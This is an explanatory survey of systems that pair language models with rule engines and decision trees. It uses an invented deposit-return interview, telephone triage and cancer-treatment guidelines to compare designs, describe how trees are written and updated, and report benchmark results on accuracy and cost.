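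| Division by Competence | The rules settle the clear cases, and an adviser gets the rest with a note from the model |
| Fail-Safe Union | The rules and the model both screen a payment, and the more cautious verdict stands |
| Model as Hypothesis Generator | The model suggests why no list arrived, and the rules test each suggestion against the dates |
| Model as Critic of the Rules | The model flags outcomes of an amended tree that contradict the reason for the amendment |
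| Rules Teach the Model | The rules supply correct answers for training or grading a model |
| Rule-Governed Memory | The rules determine which of a tenant's earlier statements still hold after a correction |

The catalogue gives useful names for the patterns, but it does not show which ones work. Seven of the thirteen, including "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", have no measurements from FrameX. The catalogue also deliberately excludes every system in which the model controls the process and uses rules as a tool.

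Five principles, or invariants, apply to all the patterns. They are a useful checklist for any constrained system, whatever engine it runs on.

The engine treats text from the model only as data. If the judge adds "so the landlord owes £900" to its reply, the engine stores the remark, but no rule uses it as a conclusion. The engine runs rules or code written by the model only after they have passed a check.

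The system also stores each model answer with the date, the prompt, the model's name and the inputs. An adviser can replay the tenant's interview from these answers months later without calling the model again, even if the provider has since replaced that model.

The third invariant is that rules decide. They determine whether a statement counts, which step comes next, when the task is finished and what the final outcome is, so the interview doesn't end just because the model outputs that it has all the information it needs.

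The system must accept an answer only on evidence that the rules can check, such as a quotation that really occurs in the tenant's message. The system may store the model's stated confidence, but only as a number. This requirement catches invented facts but not misread ones. For example, a judge that answered no to question 3 and cited "I heard nothing until May" would have passed the check, because the quotation is genuine. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible but wrong reading gets through, and that only a second reader, a person or a cross-check could stop it.

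Finally, the system must keep different failures distinct. The model may fail to respond, reply in the wrong format, or find the tenant's answer unclear. Apart from these failures, the facts may leave a question unknown. Each case calls for a different response. A tenant should have to search the junk folder because the answer is unknown, not because a server was down. Handschuh and colleagues found that a system built for comparison at a hackathon recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the judge. In the deposit interview, such a system would have counted a network fault at question 3 as proof that the landlord sent the list.

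### Reading everything first

An interview needs a person who can answer, but often there is only a document, such as a patient's record. Asking the model about the document one question at a time takes many calls. In the extract-and-execute design, the model extracts all the facts in one call, and a rule engine applies the rules to them.

MedDEx, Lu and colleagues' treatment-planning system, is a clear example because they formally specified its division of labour. Each guideline becomes a rule pack, B = (P, F, G). P lists the conditions the guideline refers to, F is a set of rules for computing further facts, and G is the decision graph, a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. A patient's case then goes through four steps.

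| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Read | (ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P) | The model M reads the record x and returns a value for each condition (ŝ) and the raw evidence (e) |
| Derive | s = ŝ ∪ F(e) | The rules F compute further facts from the evidence and add them, which gives the full patient state s |
| Execute | O = R(s) | The rule executor R follows the graph and returns the permitted options O |
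| Write | y = M(WRITE, x, s, Gₒ) | The model writes the answer y, using the guideline text for the permitted options (Gₒ) |

In the same notation, a model-walked tree is y = M(x, G), where the model M takes the record x and the whole graph G and returns an answer y.

Two restrictions separate MedDEx from that. When the model reads a record, it must choose each value from a fixed set (ŝᵢ ∈ Vᵢ). For question 3 of the deposit tree, the set would be yes, no and unknown, so the model could not answer "probably not". Each step the executor takes depends only on the current position and the patient state, vₜ₊₁ = δ(vₜ, s), so the same state always leads down the same path. The model could still read the same record differently on another day and produce a different state.

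The "derive" step moves calculations out of the model. To plan treatment for lung cancer, doctors need its stage, which combines the size and spread of the tumour (T), the lymph nodes involved (N) and any distant spread (M). The model reports only the evidence, such as a measurement or a positive node, and a calculator then applies the published staging rules. For instance, invasion of the chest wall can raise T to T3. Lu and colleagues argue that if the model supplied the stage itself, its mistakes would reach the final decision no matter how reliable the executor was. In the deposit interview, the rule engine similarly counts the days so that the model doesn't have to.

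Lu and colleagues trace one patient through their system, MedDEx. The record describes a 1.8 cm lung tumour that surgeons had already removed, cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes, and a mutation in a gene called EGFR. The model extracted these facts and the calculator returned stage T1bN1M0. The executor checked first for distant spread and found none, then confirmed that surgery was complete and selected the branch for treatment after surgery. The model then recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's own doctor had. Another system, LCAgent, missed the cancerous lymph node and got the stage wrong, although it named the same drug. MedAgents did not select a treatment setting. Because MedDEx records each step separately, a reviewer can trace a wrong plan to the extracted facts, the stage, the selected branch or the written recommendation.

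MedDEx used two or three model calls per case in these tests, usually one to read and one to write, plus another when it had to work out the stage. The rules use none, so adding questions to the tree adds little computation, whereas a steered interview uses the model for each question it asks.

The model keeps more discretion than the symbols suggest. It judges whether a clinical condition holds. If O contains several options, the model chooses among them, and in some tests it could resolve an ambiguous outcome by going back to the record. MedDEx does not ask anyone for missing facts. The model may return "unknown" for some items, such as tumour type, but the version tested filled other gaps with default values.

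ALLMTS, the main system of Janiszewski and colleagues, applies the same design to telephone triage. It uses 314 of the adult protocols that Schmitt and Thompson maintain for nurses. The model first finds the patient's age, sex and main complaint in a nurse's note, then selects a protocol. Next it fills in a separate checklist for each level of urgency, all at the same time. The software reads the checklists from the most urgent level down, and the first yes determines the recommendation. The software splits compound questions into parts, the model answers each part, and ordinary logic combines the answers. One such question is whether the patient is vomiting *and* the vomit contains blood, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The system keeps all the answers, so a nurse can see which question determined the recommendation.

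ALLMTS makes the closed-world assumption, which means it treats anything a note doesn't mention as false. It therefore gives the same answer about chest pain whether the patient denied having it or the nurse forgot to ask. Janiszewski and colleagues consider this reasonable for detailed notes, and are developing a version that records which answers are unknown and asks the caller about them.

The "write" step adds the risk that the answer a user receives will differ from the verdict the formal software reached. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines how this can happen. One remedy in the catalogue is to accept a reply only if it contains the decision word, but this check can pass a wrong reply because "not admitted" contains "admitted". Software can avoid the problem by inserting the decision and leaving the model to write the words around it.

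### Letting the rules refuse

In the propose-and-check design, the model writes an answer or suggests an action, and rules then accept or reject it. The system doesn't need a complete decision tree, only rules for what it must never allow.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for models that act on a customer's behalf, for example by exchanging an order. The software allows an action only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, no rule forbids it, and every relevant check runs without error. The last condition guards against the closed-world mistake. If the evidence for a check is missing, the software treats this as an error and refuses the action, so missing data can't be treated as permission. After a refusal, the model can receive the rule it broke and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange, and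 then try again.

For written advice, the checks usually cover sources or policy. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments. Its software checks every citation and quotation in the model's draft against the documents. If the draft fails, the software sends it back to the model once and states the problem. If the second draft also fails, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer. *PL-Guard* (2026) turns a written policy into logical rules and uses them to screen a model's responses.

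A check like this adds little work when the first proposal passes. Getting reliable facts for the rules to use is harder. Sankar and colleagues take their facts from a company's own database, so the model can't get an exchange through by asserting that the customer agreed. A deposit adviser has no such database and depends on what the tenant says. The rules could block the advice "reclaim the whole deposit" until question 3 has a recorded answer, but somebody would then have to ask that question, which would make the system more like an interview.

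An answer that the rules admit may also be poor advice. A letter to the landlord could pass because it cites a real law and names the right sum, even though the tenant would have done better to accept the £140 deduction and keep a good reference. Handschuh and colleagues say the same of their own version, which limits what can happen but doesn't establish whether an admitted proposal is the best one.

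Builders can combine these designs, which would make sense for the deposit tree. The model could first extract any answers in the tenant's opening message, which might include only the date they returned the keys. A steered interview would then cover the questions still marked unknown, and a final step would check whether the letter to the landlord matches the outcome in the trace. The tenant would have fewer questions to answer, and the system would use its model calls mainly on the facts in doubt.

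## How is a decision tree written and kept up to date?

A system can follow rules only if somebody has written them. Suppose the deposit tree came from this section of an equally invented housing act:

> A landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days of the surrender of the premises, except for any sum in a written statement of deductions sent to the tenant within that time, if the sum is (a) agreed by the tenant in writing, (b) for damage beyond fair wear and tear, or (c) for unpaid rent.

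### From a paragraph of law to a set of questions

The author first chooses an authoritative text, in the version that applies to the people who will use the tree. A housing act outranks a council's web page about it, but the act may not be enough, because courts may have decided what counts as fair wear and tear. Medical bodies give different advice on the same condition, so Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only guidelines from American sources when they turned medical recommendations into thousands of trees in *MedGuideX*.

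Next, the author lists every condition and exception. Whoever wrote the deposit tree overlooked (c), so a tenant who owes rent can get the whole deposit back. Adding one question about rent would not fix this, because a landlord's list can include both unpaid rent and a worn carpet, and the tree gives a single answer for the whole list. The author would have to ask about each item separately and subtract only the permitted ones from the deposit.

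The order of the questions determines how many the user has to answer. Question 1 comes first because a tenant who never paid a deposit shouldn't have to answer four more questions. In medicine, the author puts the most dangerous possibilities first, so a patient with a thunderclap headache reaches the emergency department before anyone asks about migraine.

A layperson must also be able to answer the questions. Few tenants know when they "surrendered the premises", but most know when they handed back the keys. Replacing the legal term with the everyday one is also a legal decision, because a tenant who left the keys with a neighbour may or may not have surrendered the flat. The tree's author must also decide in advance whether a text message from a landlord counts as a "written statement".

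The author then tests the tree on cases that a housing lawyer has worked out from the act. The most useful cases are at the edges, such as a list sent on day 30, a list sent on day 31, and a list that contains only rent. The rent case would have exposed the missing exception, provided its writer worked from the act and not the tree. Deng and colleagues had a model generate 323 test patients from their finished trees, and three clinicians reviewed 30 of these cases and found them consistent with the guidelines. Cases generated from a tree can show whether a system follows it, but they are likely to miss anything the tree leaves out.

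Finally, an expert approves the tree, and the author records the version, the date, the expert's name and the source paragraph for each question. Some programming languages help keep track of sources. Catala, which the French tax administration has used for parts of its tax law, puts each line of code beside the legal text it implements, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a system in which a model turns legal provisions into code that lawyers can inspect and correct, with separate parts for rules, exemptions and cross-references.

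### Where the time goes

People had to do all of this by hand for older expert systems, and MYCIN's builders found it a bottleneck. Little of the work could be reused for other topics, since a tree for deposits doesn't help with evictions. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that its strongest results still assume somebody has already translated the tax statutes by hand.

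Translating a legal article into a decision tree can take only a few minutes. In *From Text to Structure* (Janatian, Westermann and colleagues, 2023), four of the researchers, all with some legal education, drew decision pathways for 40 articles of the Civil Code of Quebec. They needed about three minutes for an easy article and seven for a hard one, or a little over three hours in total. GPT-4 drafted all 40 in about 15 minutes.

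But the researchers had chosen articles that did not refer to any others and left out the most complicated ones. They also wrote the criteria in legal terms instead of as questions for laypeople. A short article on its own is evidently quick to translate. The slow parts must be what this test excluded, such as the connections between articles that kept forcing Sergot and colleagues to rewrite their rules for British nationality. A model that saves a few minutes on each article would not eliminate that slower work.

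### How well do models draft legal trees?

Janatian and colleagues rated 40% of GPT-4's drafts as correct, 50% as needing only a slight adjustment, and the rest as useful starting points. For easy articles, 61% of the drafts were correct, compared with 21% for articles of normal difficulty and 25% for hard ones. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the model's version in 15 cases and the human version in 16, and rated nine pairs as equal. Five times, a researcher found a mistake in their own pathway after reading the model's.

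GPT-4 sometimes drew conclusions that the law did not support. Given a rule that tenants get their deposit back if the landlord sends no list, for example, a model might infer that they lose it if the landlord does send one. GPT-4 also left out at least one condition or conclusion in 11 of the 40 drafts. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to notice than unsupported conclusions, because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

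These results are now mainly of historical interest. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, set a harder test with a newer model, GPT-5.1. Dutch citizens and businesses use a government website to find out whether they need a permit for something like a wind turbine, and experts wrote the decision models behind it. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the relevant law, an example of a finished decision model, and the list of questions and possible outcomes, then ran its drafts on all 13,080 combinations of answers for 58 of the decision models.

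On average, the drafts gave the same result as the official version 51–53% of the time. The model drafted each of the 58 official versions five times from different examples, and for 19 of them at least one draft matched completely. But an agency without a finished version would need its own test cases to tell which of the five drafts was the good one.

A reviewer also could not judge the drafts by their shape. A draft about wind turbine noise looked much like the official version but gave the same result only 30% of the time. A draft about alarm systems had two decision points where the official version had nine, yet it gave identical results. The experts had included many steps that only passed an answer along unchanged.

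The average probably understates how useful GPT-5.1 would be, because Graus counted rare combinations of answers as heavily as common ones and switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the official models also contained a placeholder that fixed the result in advance. When he removed those models from the group that determines which permit rules apply, agreement in that group rose from 43% to 57%. Even so, a draft of this quality needs checking before publication.

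### Turning benefit rules into code

American agencies face the same task with welfare rules. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes trials at Georgetown University with SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which gives them health insurance. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find the rules in policy documents, its answers changed with the phrasing of the request. So they wrote a template by hand that listed the rules to look for, such as income limits by family size, and asked the model to fill in the values for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas.

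Without the policy manuals, GPT-4o got none of the income or asset limits right. With passages from the manuals, it filled in almost everything correctly. One exception was how long a household in Georgia stays certified for benefits. The collection lacked the passage with that information, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the value blank. A template for this job should therefore allow "not found" as a value, just as a tree allows "unknown" as an answer.

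Writing the logic was much harder than filling in values. The researchers gave GPT-4o the right extract from Georgia's manual and asked for a program to determine whether a SNAP applicant must register for work. They tried three ways of prompting it, and the best produced code that was only partly correct. The most elaborate method, which went from a summary to an outline to code, produced a program that did not run. The researchers had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the programs by reading them.

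These trials suggest that people should decide the questions and outcomes before a model drafts anything. The template did this for benefits. In the Dutch study, a list of questions and outcomes made the drafts 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the official versions. Choosing the questions and outcomes is also the work that most needs a lawyer, because it determines which facts count.

### Medical trees and who checked them

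The safest way to obtain a medical decision tree may be to copy a published flowchart. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MedDM*, searched about 5,000 medical textbooks, guidelines and similar documents for flowcharts. Five graduate students selected 1,202 that were clear and detailed enough, software read the boxes and arrows, and seven people checked the result. The main risk is misreading an arrow, because the medical logic comes from the publisher, but most recommendations don't come with a flowchart to copy.

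Deng and colleagues used a model to draft trees for headache and prostate cancer from text, and for back pain from a diagram. People first picked out the relevant sections of the text, and checked every finished tree against its guideline. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required, or combined loosely related assessments into one question. It also handled time limits less precisely than symptoms. The team mostly fixed these faults by improving the prompt and regenerating the tree.

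Even small errors like these can change the advice. If a migraine diagnosis requires at least two of three features but the tree requires all three, every patient with exactly two will take the wrong branch.

Shen and colleagues worked on a far larger scale and used GPT-5.4 for most of the work. It found 4,750 possible recommendations in 841 guideline documents. The team dropped 827 that did not link a concrete action to stated conditions, and 127 near-duplicates. GPT-5.4 turned the remaining 3,796 into trees, checked whether each was complete, clear and supported by its source, and approved 2,800. Ordinary software converted these into programs, and 2,793 worked.

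Seven trees failed at the programming stage, while nearly a thousand had failed the check before it. Turning a tree into code is evidently easier than turning prose into a tree. But the final check compared each program with its tree, so a program that accurately reproduced a wrong tree would pass.

The team found such a case in a recommendation on collecting urine from children. If a child can't provide a reliable sample in the usual way, the guideline calls for a catheter. The program could recommend both methods, because the exception did not take priority over the general rule. GPT-5.4 had passed this tree. The researchers chose which rules to check instead of sampling them at random, so the error rate is unknown. They use the programs to produce training questions for a medical model, which is less risky than advising patients, but an error in a tree still trains the model on a wrong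 answer.

| Work | What produced the trees | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Software that reads flowcharts | Seven people |
| Janatian and colleagues | GPT-4 | The researchers, against the law and their own versions |
| Deng and colleagues | A language model | People, for every tree |
| Graus | GPT-5.1 | Software, against the government's versions |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 and software, with a few rules compared with their sources afterwards |

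"Validated" means very different things in different projects. A model that misreads an exception when drafting a tree may well misread it again when checking the tree.

### Helping a model correct its draft

If a draft fails a check, the model can try again, and the wording of the error message makes a large difference. Handschuh and colleagues gave a model the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" and tested the rule it wrote on six hidden cases. All five runs ended with a rule that passed, three on the first try and two after one correction, both for the same punctuation error.

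The researchers then compared two error messages for that mistake. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts when the message gave only the character the software expected, and in all 10 when it included the rule that semicolons, not commas, must separate the items. In a wider test with 12 policies, messages that included the fix raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

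This takes little effort and saves an expert from reading drafts that cannot run. It can identify syntax errors, but it won't help with a missing exception, such as one for unpaid rent in the act, unless a test case covers it.

### Trees learned from cases

An algorithm can also build a tree from cases that people have labelled, without any authoritative text. ACT, the system by Grari and colleagues, starts with a generic question about whether an example belongs to "the positive class". A language model answers it for every case, and its answers split the cases into two groups. The model then looks for what distinguishes the correctly sorted cases from the others, and rewrites the question. After several rounds, the algorithm keeps the question that best separated the labels and repeats the process within each group. Each branch ends with the most common label among its cases.

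ACT measures separation by Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of a group that has label k. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis. The impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a question about coughing blood splits them into two groups of 50, with 45 tuberculosis patients in one and five in the other, the impurity of each group is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The algorithm averages the groups' impurities, weighted by size, so this question reduces the impurity from 0.5 to 0.18.

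With GPT-4.1 Mini, the best version classified 82% of tuberculosis test cases correctly. Its questions covered five symptoms that medical sources list, but left out four others, including chest pain and loss of appetite, and added shortness of breath and severe pain. Grari and colleagues call this strong alignment. But a doctor asked to approve the tree would probably want to know why it has no question about chest pain, and the only answer is that the question did not help to sort these particular patients.

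A learned tree is therefore easy to read but hard to justify. It also reproduces mistakes in the labels, and if it has too many levels, it fits quirks of the training cases. Learning makes more sense where no authority has written the rules down, as with spam, which ACT classified with 99% accuracy on average. Learning a tree for deposits or tax is also a problem when a new law takes effect, because nobody has decided any cases under it yet.

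### When the law or the guideline changes

Suppose the legislature cuts the landlord's time limit from 30 days to 21 for tenants who hand back their keys on or after 1 January. The number appears in questions 2 and 3 and in the instruction to wait, so the maintainer has to change it in all three places. But a tenant who handed them back in December and asks for advice in February still needs the old limit, so the maintainer must keep both versions and use the date the keys were returned to choose between them. The old test cases should give the same results, and the new limit needs its own cases at days 21 and 22.

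Tax software needs updating every year. Many changes are new values in existing rules, such as thresholds and the tax table, and a maintainer can check them one by one. A new deduction is more work because it adds questions and can alter calculations further down the form. Last year's version must also remain available for people who file late or correct an old return. The maintainer works to a deadline because taxpayers will use the new version even if testing isn't finished. One state official told the Digital Benefits Network that updating the code in old benefit systems was "a scramble".

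A medical guideline may change at any time, so someone has to watch for revisions. A revision can move a threshold, replace a treatment or reorder the steps, so a clinician needs to review the affected branches again. Shen and colleagues kept only the newest version when their collection contained duplicates, but even that version may be old. The guideline behind the faulty urine rule dates from 2010.

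Maintainers would have less to do if governments published laws as code. New South Wales did this with its community gaming regulation in 2020, and the state's consumer agency used the code to build a compliance tool. Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since 2018. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on rules like benefit eligibility and tax calculation. In the United States, no government agency had made its eligibility code open source when the Digital Benefits Network published its report.

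Models can also help with updates. In a test by Handschuh and colleagues on the European rules for compensating air passengers, a requested change to the rules corrected all six failing cases without breaking any others, and it passed review. Their software also lists every decision that a proposed change would alter, and a person then decides whether to adopt the change. For the deposit tree, that list should contain only tenants who returned their keys on or after 1 January. If it includes a tenant who returned them in December, the maintainer has made a mistake.

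## Does the constraint make answers more accurate?

If a constrained system gives more accurate answers than an ordinary chatbot, that may be only because it contains the right rules. A fairer test is to give both systems the same rules, with the chatbot's model applying them from its prompt and ordinary software applying them in the constrained system. Any difference in accuracy should then come from enforcing the rules in software.

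Giving a model the rules can make its answers much more accurate. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 decision trees from an alliance of American cancer centres into 7,747 multiple-choice questions. Each question described a patient and asked for the next step, and the options were the endpoints of one tree. Of the 25 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best. Most models improved when the prompt included the relevant tree. Meditron-70B, a model trained on medical texts, went from 23% to 46% on a score that gives more weight to questions with more options. Training models on the trees beforehand mostly made little difference.

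Those models are old, and some of the questions may be too easy. Li and colleagues print a sample question about which consolidation therapy is appropriate, but the case description already includes the doctors' plan to give arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. Still, the gain from adding the tree is large enough to mislead anyone who compares a constrained system with a model that has no rules.

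### What happens as the interview gets longer

Handschuh and colleagues ran the fairer test, using invented intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions. They fixed the design and the criteria before the first run. The test compared a steered interview, which was the constrained version, with a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) that held the conversation itself and applied the same rules from its prompt.

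| Length of protocol | Model applying the rules | Constrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 questions | 58 or more of 60 right | 60 of 60 right |
| 64 questions | 39 of 60 right | All right |
| 96 questions | 31 of 60 right | All right |

The constrained system was right in all 770 of its runs. Up to 48 questions, the model alone was not measurably worse.

The model's accuracy then fell suddenly, so its mistakes do not seem to build up at a steady rate. If it made an independent mistake on 0.7% of questions, it would get about 60 × 0.993⁶⁴ ≈ 38 conversations right at 64 questions and 31 at 96, which is close to what happened. But it would also get only 43 right at 48 questions, and it actually got at least 58. A developer who tested a prompt with 40 questions and found it reliable would have had no warning of the drop at 64.

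Of the model's 50 errors at the two longest lengths, 45 were unsafe. Skipped questions could explain this, because a danger sign can't change the outcome if the model never asks about it. Handschuh and colleagues describe skipping questions as the usual problem with long protocols in a prompt.

The perfect score warrants some caution because the conversations were synthetic. The reading step evidently interpreted these answers with little difficulty, but answers from real people would probably be harder to interpret.

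A model can lose track when compiling a list from many documents, as it can in a long interview. Handschuh and colleagues also asked questions about a portfolio of 100 agreements, spread over 376 documents. The model alone handled single decisions and four-step chains of reasoning correctly, but at a low reasoning setting it got none of six complete lists exactly right. The system answered all ten questions correctly when the model only extracted the facts, and rules then compiled the lists. Someone completing a tax return has a similar problem if the year's dividends are spread over dozens of statements, because one missing payment makes the total wrong.

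### Smaller models and the cost of running them

The constraint improved accuracy most for weaker models. With its reasoning switched off, one model got 10 of 30 conversations right when it applied the rules itself and 30 of 30 when software applied them.

Handschuh and colleagues then tried six models that can run on an organisation's own computers. They ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. None met the accuracy criterion when it applied the rules itself. In the constrained system, a model with 9 billion parameters was enough for single decisions. The six models came from different families and only some used reasoning, so the test can't separate the effect of size from the effects of those differences. When the models worked alone, reasoning appeared to matter more than size.

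A clinic or an advice charity that doesn't want to send people's details to an outside company could run a small model itself and still apply a protocol reliably, provided the model can interpret the answers.

A small model can also sort text more accurately when it has fewer options to consider at once. In one test, a model with 8 billion parameters sorted requests into 77 categories. It did 6 percentage points better when rules made it choose a group first and then a category within that group than when it saw all 77 at once. When a single long prompt described the groups instead, accuracy collapsed.

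Saving money is a weaker reason to add the constraint. The two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions, because companies that sell access to models charge less for text the model has already processed. Without that discount, a model working alone should cost more, since it has to process its long list of rules again at every turn.

For documents, whether extracting the facts saves money depends on how often people use them. Extraction from the 100 agreements had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while using the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. If applying the rules then costs almost nothing, the extraction pays for itself after about 36 questions. A tenant with one question about one lease would not save money this way.

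### A triage test that the model alone was winning

In the most informative of these comparisons, Handschuh and colleagues simulated 14 callers to a telephone triage line and ran each design 280 times. The constrained system initially did worse, choosing the right level of care in 243 runs, compared with 274 for the model alone.

All 37 of the constrained system's errors had the same cause. The rules worked as intended, but the judge model gave them wrong inputs. The researchers found the cause by reading the judge's recorded verdicts and reasons, and they corrected the judge in one place.

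| | Model alone | Constrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14 callers, before the correction | 274 of 280 | 243 of 280 |
| Original 14 callers, after the correction | 274 of 280 (not rerun for the correction) | 278 of 280 |

The corrected system was right in 199 of 200 runs with new callers. This is better evidence than the 278 from the original callers, whose conversations the researchers had already studied when they made the correction. They concluded that the two designs were equally accurate, allowing for chance, and that the constrained system cost less per call.

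The rules did not make triage measurably more accurate here, even after the repair, but they did make the errors easy to trace. It is hard to say how much the model alone would have improved with similar attention. A developer can also study a model's mistakes and rewrite its prompt, but a new prompt can change answers that used to be right.

Making this comparison before launch also matters, because a real triage line using the first version would have given about one caller in eight the wrong level of care, while keeping a complete record of how it reached each decision.

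### Cancer guidelines and small models

Lu and colleagues provide a larger set of comparisons with MedDEx, their extract-and-execute system. They tested it only with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the results are good evidence about small models but weak evidence about the ones most people use.

The tests used two sets of invented cases, MedGUIDE and MEGA-CDP. MEGA-CDP, which comes from *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, requires both a conclusion and the path to it. The table compares MedDEx with a single model and with the best of the other methods, such as teams of models or repeated searches of the guideline. In all of these alternatives, a model applied the guideline.

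| Test | Base model | Single model | Best other method | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, correct option | Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| MedGUIDE, correct option | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| MEGA-CDP, agreement on conclusion | Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 83.7% | 96.3% |
| MEGA-CDP, agreement on conclusion | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 75.0% | 92.2% |

On MedGUIDE, MedDEx beat the best other method by less than half a point. Lu and colleagues explain that several options can remain after the software follows the tree, and the model then has to choose among them. MedDEx's advantage there was its speed compared with a team of models. It took 1.1 seconds per case, while the team took 152 and a single model took 0.9.

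On MEGA-CDP, MedDEx outscored the single-model setup by 13 points with one language model and 18 with the other. But each case in that benchmark was generated from one path through a tree, so that it would lead to one conclusion, and MedDEx follows the same trees. The trees are also assumed to be correct, so once the model has read a case correctly, the software can hardly go wrong. Real patients are less likely to fit a single path.

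#### Real patients, identical facts

LungCURE, the third test, uses the records of 1,000 real lung cancer patients in Chinese and English and compares each recommended plan with the one the patient's doctor wrote. MedDEx determined the exact stage of the cancer more often than any other method in all six combinations of model and language, but its accuracy was only 18% to 32%. When it was given the correct stage, it recommended the treatment closest to the doctor's plan in five of the six combinations. LCAgent, which also uses rules to select the guideline, came closest in the sixth.

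One experiment on these records nearly isolates the effect of the constraint. Lu and colleagues gave the model and the rule engine the same patient facts and the correct stage, and each chose one of nine treatment scenarios. They then gave the model progressively more help.

| Who chose, and with what help | Exact scenario | Broad group of scenarios | Exact scenario, metastatic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
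| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 4.9% |
| Plus the guideline's own entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 49.1% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| Plus nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% | 11.0% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% | 94.2% | 86.8% |

The entry rules helped the model greatly, but it remained about 20 points behind the rule engine. With step-by-step reasoning, it found the right broad group as often as the rule engine did, but then often chose the wrong scenario within that group. The gap was widest for patients whose cancer had spread. For these patients, the rules check for a treatable mutation, earlier treatment and the number of tumours in a fixed order, and the model had to track all of these conditions.

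Two more attempts to improve the model's answers also failed. Combining five answers gave 36.1% accuracy. Forcing the answer into a fixed format, without room for reasoning, gave 12.0%, so a fixed format is a poor substitute for rules that determine the answer.

The rule engine's 79.9% is the share of cases in which it chose the scenario that the researchers had inferred from keywords in the doctor's plan. Doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline, so the engine didn't necessarily misapply the guideline in the other fifth of cases. For the same reason, a higher score wouldn't prove that a patient received better treatment.

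The effect on the final plan was also smaller than one would expect from these figures. When the model, rather than the rules, chose the scenario, the plan's agreement with the doctor's fell by 4.7 points. It fell by 15.7 points when the model had to write the plan from all nine guidelines instead of only the selected one. The rules therefore help partly by removing irrelevant text before the model writes the plan.

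#### The same rules with worse inputs

Lu and colleagues also tested the same rule engine with worse inputs. When they replaced the structured facts and calculated stage with a free-text description and the model's estimate of the stage, the engine's agreement with the doctors' scenarios fell from 67.0% to 24.7%.

LCAgent works from inputs of this kind. On the full task in English, it scored lower than a plain prompt with all three models, by 6 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 12 with Llama-3.1-8B, and less than half a point with Qwen3-8B. In Chinese, it scored higher than the plain prompt with all three. The English results show that a system with a rule engine can give worse advice than the model it is built on, though the rules may not be the cause, because LCAgent differs from a plain prompt in several ways.

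### Where the model alone did as well or better

Handschuh and colleagues begin their advice on choosing a design with the situations in which a model alone is good enough. Adding their triage result and the English results for LCAgent gives this list:

- **Few questions.** Up to 48 questions, the reasoning model got at least 58 of 60 conversations right, against 60 of 60 for the constrained system.
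- **Clear documents.** On a review of five tidy documents, a strong model was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case instead of 0.72 and took a third of the time.
- **Long interviews, if cost is the only concern.** The two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions, although their accuracy was very different.
- **A model that quotes badly.** A model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of facts correctly on its own and 45% in the constrained system.
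- **Telephone triage.** The model alone was ahead before the correction to the judge and level afterwards.
- **Treatment plans from English records.** A plain prompt beat LCAgent with all three small models.

The quoting result shows how a safeguard can reduce accuracy. The system accepted a fact only if the model quoted the document word for word. The small model often read the fact correctly but did not copy the words exactly, so the system rejected correct answers. Relaxing the rule would recover those facts but could also let in some that the document does not contain.

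These results give little reason to expect a rule engine to be more accurate than a strong reasoning model on something like the five-question deposit tree, if the model has the same five questions in its prompt. MYCIN's usual 50 or 60 questions would fall in the range where the model in this test began to fail.

### Will stronger models make the constraint unnecessary?

There is a fairly good case that capable models don't need the constraint to be accurate. With reasoning alone, one model went from getting 10 of 30 conversations right to near-perfect scores on protocols of up to 48 questions. A better model might manage 96 questions, and few people seeking advice would answer that many. The large gains in the MedDEx tests came from models so small that they struggled to keep a handful of conditions in order. At triage, the model alone matched the constrained system without anyone writing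 or maintaining rules for software to run.

Results for larger models make this less certain. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* gave 16 models the full guideline for each case and let them apply it themselves. In one version, the model saw the whole case at once, and in the other it had to ask for the facts one question at a time.

| Model | Correct decision, whole case supplied | Correct decision, model asks the questions | Conversations completed properly |
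|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 26.7% | 97.7% |

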